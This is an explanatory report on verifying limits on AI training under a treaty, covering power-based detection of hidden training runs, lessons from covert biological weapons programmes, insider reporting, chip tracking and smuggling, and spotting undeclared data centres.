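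Training and serving use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic, but at every step of training the chips must also work out how to adjust the weights and then share their results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that, in ordinary large-scale training, power use therefore rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate, in a regular cycle that repeats about once a second. Serving doesn't have this cycle because customers' requests come and go irregularly.

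A detector cannot always rely on that difference. When a served model processes a long prompt, it uses the chip's arithmetic units heavily, as training does, so a detector may confuse the two. A developer can also obscure the rhythm of training by adding pauses or varying the amount of work in each step, or can alternate short bursts of training with real serving.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as serving customers, so a power meter on those chips would be unlikely to detect training. Only the adjustments look different, and they may occupy a small part of the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the line between training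 and serving may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability while in use.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the re-running test. Each version of the model generates the data used to train the next, so nobody can shuffle the data in advance, and the developer regains some freedom to order the data to its advantage. Inspectors would have to check how the model generated the data as well as how the developer used it.

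Scher and Thiergart favour a physical barrier instead. Engineers could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange in training. At Cankaya and colleagues' figures of 2,000 tokens per chip per second and about 200 bytes per token, each group would send out roughly 51 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a model with 400 billion weights, or 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, would take more than four hours. Ordinary training exchanges updates about once a second.

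This barrier needs only modest changes to existing equipment, and inspectors can check it without seeing any code. But it gets weaker as researchers find ways to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning may be one of the easier kinds of training to do despite the barrier, because the model's attempts are text and would pass through the slow connections like any other answers. The developer would still have to send new weights to each group, but might do so only a few times a day.

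### What researchers have tested

By late 2026, the most advanced tests on real hardware tried to recognise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the readings that chips report about their own activity. It drew on more than 100 hours of readings from 152 workloads, 59 of which were training jobs disguised as something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the electric current of a single Nvidia H200 chip from outside. Both teams trained a program on labelled examples of different kinds of work.

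Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also put a current probe on one H200, but he trained his detector only on the declared work. It flagged anything that looked different, so he did not have to guess how a developer might disguise AI training.

| Study | Measurement | Main result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | Caught 43% of one disguised form of training |
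| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one chip | 97% accuracy in telling training from other work | Caught 48–88% of a similar form, until a second test raised this to at least 98% |
| Kimpson | Current of one chip | Caught all 188 hidden bursts of training | Missed all 188 after faulty calibration |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a whole site | Caught at least 96% of undisguised runs | Missed up to 73% of five-minute samples of a heavily disguised run |

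Rahman and Tajdari's method is the cheapest because it needs no new instruments. But the developer controls the chips that supply the readings, so the method would work against a hostile government only if the chips were secure. A probe outside the chip avoids that problem.

Kimpson's bursts of training during ordinary serving lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. His detector typically raised the alarm 3 seconds after a burst began, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These are strong results, although the model had only 168 million weights and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 an hour. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but inspectors would clearly need a way to combine signals from many chips.

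The calibration may be a more serious weakness. The detector has to learn what declared work looks like from recordings of the developer's own chips, and the developer could tamper with those recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with about 28 minutes of recordings. When he inserted 90 seconds of training into them, the detector missed the best-disguised run completely and raised no extra alarms. It still recognised undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test with a known training job. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely and test the detector with well-disguised training.

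Measuring a whole site would take far fewer instruments. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter that took two readings a second was enough. Over a full day, their method caught at least 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. Small-scale experiments suggested that a developer using that disguise would need roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. But the main training run in these simulations took up 90% of the chips' peak power, and the researchers treated smaller training jobs as background. The simulations therefore provide little evidence on whether the method would catch a developer that hides a run in 5% of a very large site. The researchers have not yet tried the method on measurements from a real data centre.

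The other methods are further behind. Confidential computing works in pilots, and researchers have re-run parts of small training jobs. Certificates that a developer cannot withhold, network taps that can confirm a whole declaration, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, and a complete system of compute accounting exist only as designs. None of the hardware tests in the table involved a training run across thousands of chips, the kind a treaty would cover.

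### When the instruments leave doubt

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that nobody has built. Inspectors could live near a site, count its chips, watch them with sealed cameras and check the wiring. They could also interview staff, since an elaborate deception would need engineers. With these measures, inspectors can confirm that nobody has moved or rewired the chips, but not what the chips calculated.

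Koopmanschap and Barten therefore rely on a cruder fallback. If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the operator switches those chips off and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator shuts down the whole site. This needs no new science, because it is easy to tell when a chip is off and to cut a data centre's power. For this reason, they consider known sites a manageable part of enforcement.

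They are probably right about what is technically possible. But the fallback is hard to accept politically, because a government would have to agree in advance to idle equipment worth billions of dollars whenever a rival's inspectors were unsure. Better instruments would reduce how often anyone had to demand this.

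## How covert programmes stayed hidden and were exposed

Meters and network taps only work at data centres that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to break a development-stage rule could train its model somewhere else, so the evidence would have to come from outside any inspected site. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention gives examples of such evidence. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all signed the convention and went on to develop biological weapons in secret. In each case, outsiders learned the most from people who had worked on the programme and from its documents.

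### A weapons programme inside a civilian industry

The Soviet leadership decided to use genetic engineering to build a new generation of biological weapons while it was negotiating the treaty that would ban them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and he reportedly said the Party would pay for a weapon but never for new medicines.

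In April 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to make drugs and vaccines, and to a large extent did. By 1988 it had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Several of its factories made civilian products but could switch to weapons agents in a war, so they would have looked like pharmaceutical plants in satellite photographs.

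Biopreparat also kept secrets from its own staff. Party and military leaders made the main decisions, and Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to hear about them. Some learned about the wider programme from military scientists they worked with, often in relaxed moments. Most official records are still closed, so historians depend heavily on what these people later said and wrote.

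### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Spores had escaped from an anthrax production plant at Compound 19, a military site in the city, after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter in a vent. Soviet officials blamed infected meat for the outbreak, which killed at least 64 people.

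Western analysts did not notice the outbreak at the time. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the American investigation through declassified documents. The first report appeared in October 1979, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with close ties to Soviet émigrés. As more reports followed, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. These showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The United States had held some of the evidence for months without knowing where to look.

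By March 1980 an American interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the site had an active biological weapons programme, in a paper now published as the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but did not think the evidence showed the site was still producing them.

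The committee was right about the source of the outbreak, but American intelligence got several details wrong. Early accounts described an explosion and put the death toll as high as a thousand or more. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, analysts assumed that contaminated meat had caused a second wave, but inhaled spores can take weeks to make someone ill.

These errors gave outsiders good reasons for doubt. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He noticed that nobody had reported the intestinal anthrax that contaminated meat should have caused. This made him distrust the sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. The American government was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators, including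 Meselson, later found unsubstantiated. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation of Sverdlovsk "completely plausible", and the next year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

Meselson changed his mind once he could visit. In 1992 and 1993 his team interviewed families, examined autopsy slides and plotted where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

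That settled where the spores came from, 15 years after the accident, but not what they were for. Meselson thought that less than a gram might have escaped, which would be consistent with defensive research, while American weapons experts thought that pounds must have escaped. Insiders provided better evidence of the spores' purpose. A translated Russian official note in the Meselson Archive repeats the finding that infected meat was to blame, but describes the military unit at the site as one that "produces combat bacterial preparations".

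After the accident, the Soviet Union stopped making anthrax in Sverdlovsk and built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of spores in 220 days. The United States did not learn its full extent until a team visited in 1995. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of the 1980s, which many people took for Cold War propaganda, had understated the problem.

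### Two defectors and a confession

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He described Biopreparat's size to the British and said it was developing genetically engineered pathogens. Britain and the United States already had considerable intelligence pointing to an offensive Soviet programme. But David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected Soviet sites, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get senior policymakers' attention.

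The American and British governments acted slowly on Pasechnik's evidence. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the subject when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989, because Germany's future and other matters seemed more pressing. The two governments protested privately in May 1990. The British press first printed Pasechnik's name in January 1993, according to The Spectator (1993). For more than three years, most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention lacked the best evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking it.

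*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal documents that show how Soviet officials responded. They knew that Pasechnik could reveal most of their secrets, but they decided to keep up the false story about Sverdlovsk. When the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States, the defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet statement, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea the next day. After the protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

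Each false statement had made the truth harder to admit, and the confession came only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told Bush that the accusations were true, and repeated this publicly in May. Yeltsin had been the Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the security service and the army had lied to him about it.

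That autumn a more senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, reached the United States. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew far more about the whole organisation than Pasechnik did. He had also helped receive the first Western visitors, and he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived them.

Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials contradicted Yeltsin's admission and again described the Soviet programme as purely defensive.

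### What the visitors saw

The first visits took place in January 1991, when Gorbachev let a joint American and British team into four Biopreparat institutes. Kelly, who took part in all the visits, describes long negotiations beforehand over access, team size and which sites to include. These negotiations gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

At Obolensk, officials invented a quarantine to keep the team out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that machines for milling agents into powder were for grinding salt. The team left more suspicious than it had arrived, but without proof that would have convinced a neutral judge.

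The three governments agreed on formal rules in September 1992, and in 1993 and 1994 the team visited four sites, including Obolensk again. At three of them it found signs of work done since the Convention took effect, such as large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for weapons-filling equipment. The Russian side defined each site by its legal boundaries, so if a suspicious building next door belonged to another organisation, the team could enter it only by giving up one of its other visits.

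Russia also demanded equal treatment, and its inspectors visited American and British companies. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it let the inspectors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to America's rejection of the inspection protocol in 2001, though the American negotiator denied that lobbying had decided the matter.

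The process had stalled by 1996. The team had confirmed Pasechnik's description of the sites it saw, but it never entered the military laboratories at the centre of the programme. Kelly's main lesson is that the visits depended on intelligence. The inspectors had no truthful declaration to check against, so they had to judge what they saw by what the defectors had told them.

### Iraq under inspection

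Iraq faced much tougher inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. The Council also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors had the right to enter sites without notice, interview staff and demand documents.

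For four years Iraq maintained that its biological work had involved ten people doing defensive research. UNSCOM inspectors disproved this partly by checking Iraq's supplies. In autumn 1994, according to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, they tried to match the growth media and equipment that Iraq had acquired with known uses. Growth media are the nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes, and hospitals use small amounts to identify infections. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reports that the inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes of media. This strengthened their suspicion of Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq presented as an animal-feed factory.

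This method did not depend on what inspectors could see inside a plant. An importer leaves records with foreign suppliers, who have no part in the deception. (Sales records for AI chips might serve the same purpose.)

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how Iraq's admissions came in stages. On 1 July 1995 Iraq acknowledged an offensive programme but denied having put any agent into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the general who had run the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and soon afterwards UNSCOM obtained a large collection of documents.

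Iraq first admitted to the programme five weeks before Hussein Kamel's defection, which people often credit with exposing it. By then, the inspectors had already shown that the official story was impossible. Iraq was also under pressure from sanctions, and had tied its cooperation to progress on lifting them. The defection then made it risky to keep lying, because Kamel might tell the inspectors the truth at any moment.

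By Iraq's later account, its biological weapons programme was small, with about 18 people at the main research site after 1987 and eight running an early production plant with a single 450-litre fermenter. The Al Hakam plant still made more than 8,000 litres of anthrax in 1990. Iraq's case suggests that a dangerous effort can stay fairly small, and a secret is harder to discover through insiders when few people know it.

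### Proving that a programme has ended

According to the Iraq Inquiry, Hussein Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began. Iraq had done this in secret, although the Security Council had required it to destroy them under supervision. It had also used false claims of destruction to hide other things. For instance, it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when the real number was 83, to conceal that it was building its own engines.

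UNSCOM therefore could not confirm the claim even if it was true. In January 1999 its chairman sent the Security Council a report on what remained unresolved, which the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors circulated as a *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). According to the report, Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors for their first four years, and UNSCOM had to withdraw earlier positive findings that had relied on Iraq's word. UNSCOM could not compare the biological weapons Iraq had made with those it had destroyed, because it had no reliable figure for either.

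The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, partly on the grounds that it still had biological weapons. Investigators later found no stockpile and concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The American claims had relied partly on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing his account of mobile weapons laboratories. Western governments had underestimated the Soviet programme for years before Pasechnik arrived, but in Iraq they believed in a programme that no longer existed. Defectors' testimony needs checking, and Pasechnik's became much stronger after inspectors visited the sites he described.

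### What the known cases have in common

South Africa's Project Coast hid its research in front companies that looked like private laboratories. The American and British governments protested to the South African government about the programme in 1994. The public learned the details after police arrested the project's head, Wouter Basson, on drug charges in 1997 and found trunks of documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined crimes of the apartheid era, then questioned the scientists in public hearings.

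| Programme | Years hidden | Staff | First important clue | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 20, until Yeltsin's admission in 1992 | 30,000–40,000 in Biopreparat | Émigré reports about Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Pasechnik's testimony, 1989 |
| Iraq | About 10, from 1985 to 1995 | About 18 at the main research site in the late 1980s, by Iraq's account | Unexplained growth media | Admissions and documents after Hussein Kamel's defection, 1995 |
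| South Africa | About 13, from 1981 until the protests of 1994 | No reliable total | Foreign intelligence | Seized documents and public testimony, 1997–98 |

None of the decisive evidence came from the Convention's own procedures. Most of it came to light during political upheaval: the Soviet Union was breaking up, Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and South Africa was replacing its government. A stable state with a loyal security service might have kept its programme secret for longer.

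The table can only include programmes that somebody discovered. A programme that a government closed quietly, destroying the files, would not appear here. The average time to discovery is therefore probably longer than these cases suggest, by an unknown amount. For the same reason, if no violations of a future AI treaty were exposed, that would be weak evidence that everyone was complying.

### Asking the people who build AI

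Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These need no new hardware, so governments could start using them sooner than the technical layers. They might also catch attempts to defeat the hardware. A government that wanted to put a secret flaw into its AI chips, for example, would need engineers to design it, and an ordinary change to a chip design passes through several levels of approval.

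Baker and colleagues outline a whistleblower programme in which employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared to inspectors. An engineer who trains a model might not otherwise know that the company had described the work differently. Staff would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer or a government to silence them. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. To protect trade secrets, employees would report privately and only on an agreed set of questions.

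To get information from staff who would rather not talk, inspectors would interview them about the same events and look for inconsistencies. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to work that their superiors then denied, which is the kind of result inspectors would hope for. But a government can rehearse its staff or let inspectors meet only the ones it trusts. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

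Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Smaller countries would have to rely on what larger ones chose to share. After the flawed intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2003, many would want to see the evidence, but sharing it may endanger the person who supplied it.

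### What the law protects in 2026

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. Frontier developers may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Nor may their contracts forbid such reports. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep those who use it informed.

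The main weakness is that the definition of a covered employee includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training cluster might be the first to notice an undeclared run, but would probably have to rely on more general employment law. The EU protects more people, because the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees.

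Both laws protect people who report to their own authorities. Neither gives an engineer a right to tell a rival government's inspectors that a declaration was false, and doing so could break trade-secret or espionage laws. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers would need each party to create that right in its domestic law. The laws also work mainly against employers. If the government ran the secret project, an employee would have to report it to that same government.

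### How likely is a leak?

A simple formula gives the chance that at least one insider comes forward. If n people know about a violation, and each has an independent chance p of reporting it, then:

Chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that one person stays silent is (1 − p), so the chance that all n people do is (1 − p)^n. With 500 insiders who each have a 0.5% chance of talking, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.995^500, or about 8%, so the chance of exposure is about 92%.

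Five hundred people is a realistic size for a large AI project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
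| 1,254 | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 287 | 0.5% | 76% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% |

The 0.5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Far fewer people may also know about the violation than work on the project. A developer could tell most of its engineers that a run had approval and let only 50 know that it did not. AI systems are also taking over more of the engineering, which leaves fewer possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require automated engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it, although someone would have to check that nobody had trained this behaviour out of them.

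The formula also leaves out time. Suppose 0.5% is each person's chance of reporting over five years. Over a six-month training run it would be about 0.05%, and with 500 insiders the chance of exposure before the run ended would be 22%. Pasechnik's defection was useful even after 15 years because the Soviet programme was still running. A report that arrives after a developer has trained and copied a model would be too late to prevent either step.

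### Why Biopreparat does not fit the formula

Biopreparat had at least 30,000 employees by the 1980s, yet no major defector appeared for 15 years. If all of them had known about the weapons work and each had had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, about 150 would have been expected to come forward, and the chance that nobody did would have been roughly 1 in 10^65. For even a 50% chance that nobody reported it, each employee's chance of doing so would have had to be about 1 in 43,000.

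Part of the explanation is that far fewer than 30,000 people understood what they were working on. But thousands of scientists and technicians must have had some idea, and the formula would still predict an early leak from a group that size. Its larger error is assuming that people decide independently whether to leak. Biopreparat's staff lived under the same security service, needed the same permission to travel, and had no safe person to tell, so whatever kept one of them quiet probably kept the others quiet too.

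Suppose the project in the example still has 500 insiders but is equally likely to be open or tightly controlled. Each insider has a 1% chance of reporting an open project and no chance of reporting a controlled one. The average chance per person is still 0.5%, but the chance of exposure falls from 92% to about 50%. Adding insiders could not raise it above 50%, because nobody can report a controlled project.

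Today's commercial AI developers are much closer to the open kind. Their engineers change employers, travel and talk to journalists, and many have colleagues in rival companies. The 92% estimate may therefore be reasonable for a private company in a democracy, at least where the staff understand what is happening. It is a poor guide to a classified government project, which is what rivals in a treaty would worry about most.

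A treaty could make exposure more likely by changing the conditions that all insiders share. Pasechnik worked for Biopreparat for years but spoke only when he reached Paris. The right to travel, or to meet foreign inspectors alone at regular intervals, might therefore achieve more than a larger reward that insiders have no safe way to claim.

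## Finding undeclared data centres

A government that hid a data centre would avoid inspection, and an insider might not expose it until the forbidden model was finished. Koonin doubts that outsiders could find such a site by other means. He writes that a national AI programme has no "unique observable footprint", and he considers AI development harder to detect than work on nuclear or biological weapons.

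Nuclear weapons programmes need large plants that satellites can photograph and special materials that inspectors can track. Biological weapons need neither, but Koonin thinks they leave some signs. Companies that make DNA can check orders for the sequences of dangerous pathogens. A weapons programme may need large trials on animals or people, and a government planning an attack might first vaccinate its own population. He argues that AI development "provides nothing equivalent", because training a dangerous system looks the same from outside as training a commercial one.

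*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It argues that frontier AI requires large amounts of computing power, that the hardware is easier to detect than data or algorithms, and that governments can restrict chips because they are physical objects.

The two sides partly disagree about what an outsider needs to find. A vaccination campaign is useful evidence because it suggests what a government intends. Nothing visible from outside a data centre would suggest intent, but a compute threshold applies whatever the intent. The outsider only has to find the chips, and inspectors can then check what they are running. Koonin's example of a model trained on a rented cluster is weaker than it looks, because the rented chips are in a cloud company's data centre, which inspectors probably know about already.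 A government that wants to avoid detection needs its own chips and a building with power and cooling for them.

### What a hidden cluster could train

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. If each one does an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the earlier example of a known site, then N of them need this long to do C operations:

Training time in seconds = C ÷ (N × 4 × 10^14)

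With 10,000 chips, the cluster does 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do the same amount of computing in two months for GPT-4 and a little over six months for GPT-5. Training Koonin's 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 18 days of computing on 10,000 chips or six months on 1,000.

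To enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a search has to find sites with about 10,000 chips. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest in the treaty proposals, it has to find sites with about 100. Searches will also have to find smaller sites as developers need less compute for the same capability.

### Following new chips from the factory

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Three firms make the special fast memory the chips need, and TSMC does most of the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to watch.

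The supply of AI chips is a bottleneck, and biological weapons have nothing comparable. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the system. They would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

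A government might try to build a secret factory instead. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible for frontier chips today because the plants are too large and complex to hide. China's existing chip industry is a more immediate problem, since a treaty would have to give foreign inspectors access to it. The Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But if Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would be 400,000, enough for 40 clusters of 10,000.

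Inspectors also need to know if somebody moves a chip after installation. Besides visits and cameras, they could use chips that report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server.

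This method would show only a chip's rough location, so governments may accept it more readily than visits. Rahman adds that if many chips stopped replying at once, that would itself be a warning. But Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They expect the method to need chips that are better protected against tampering.

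### The chips already sold

Tracking from the factory would not cover chips that companies bought before an agreement. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how many exist from chipmakers' accounts, industry analysts and press reports, then works out who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten used its figures and found that, of 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million could be traced to an owning company. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents.)

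Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers, who are counted as a single group. Nearly 3.4 million are in a category called "Other", which according to Epoch AI includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, national laboratories and businesses that run their own models. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

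That limit is very uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted for in total.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI's count doesn't record which country the chips are in, and a cloud company may have data centres in several. A government could also order a company to move some of its chips to a secret site. One per cent of the 15.7 million traced chips would be enough to fill 15 clusters of 10,000 chips each.

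Researchers have physically located a much smaller share. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house 15% of the 20.2 million chips, Koopmanschap and Barten report. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a broader search would find more. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to significant computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier public dataset that listed more than 500 systems but covered only 10–20% of existing capacity.

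Governments working together could do better, because they could demand customer records and send inspectors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under a joint agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. If one government put them all in one cluster, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

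### What smuggling shows about chip tracking

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results show how well governments can track chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity.

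The estimate combines two calculations. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations, then increased it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. It assumed that 25% is discovered, but considered 10% to 80% plausible. This gave about 530,000. The second calculation multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amounts they seemed to handle, and gave about 700,000.

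The analyst Aqib Zakaria reached a similar total of 452,000, with a range that largely overlaps Epoch AI's. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates drew on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

In one of the largest alleged cases, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI also cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's servers. If those figures are right, about 50,000 processors were missing even though their owner was on record.

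Trade records can reveal gaps in reporting even when no one admits to them. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The research organisation C4ADS (2026) used similar records to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. UN inspectors in Iraq used suppliers' records of growth media in the same way.

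Smuggling on this scale is a bad sign for chip tracking, but a treaty would have some advantages over export controls. No registry currently tracks chips after they are sold. Selling smuggled chips is also legal inside China, so the local authorities have little reason to stop it. Under a treaty, both governments would have promised to account for their chips. That would do more to deter private smugglers than to deter a government buying chips for a secret project. Records held in other countries would be the best evidence against such a government.

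### What a data centre looks like from outside

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment to match its size. This equipment is the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images.

Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents use about 10 MW and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That many chips would normally need large water-cooled chillers or a row of tall cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a building this small would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

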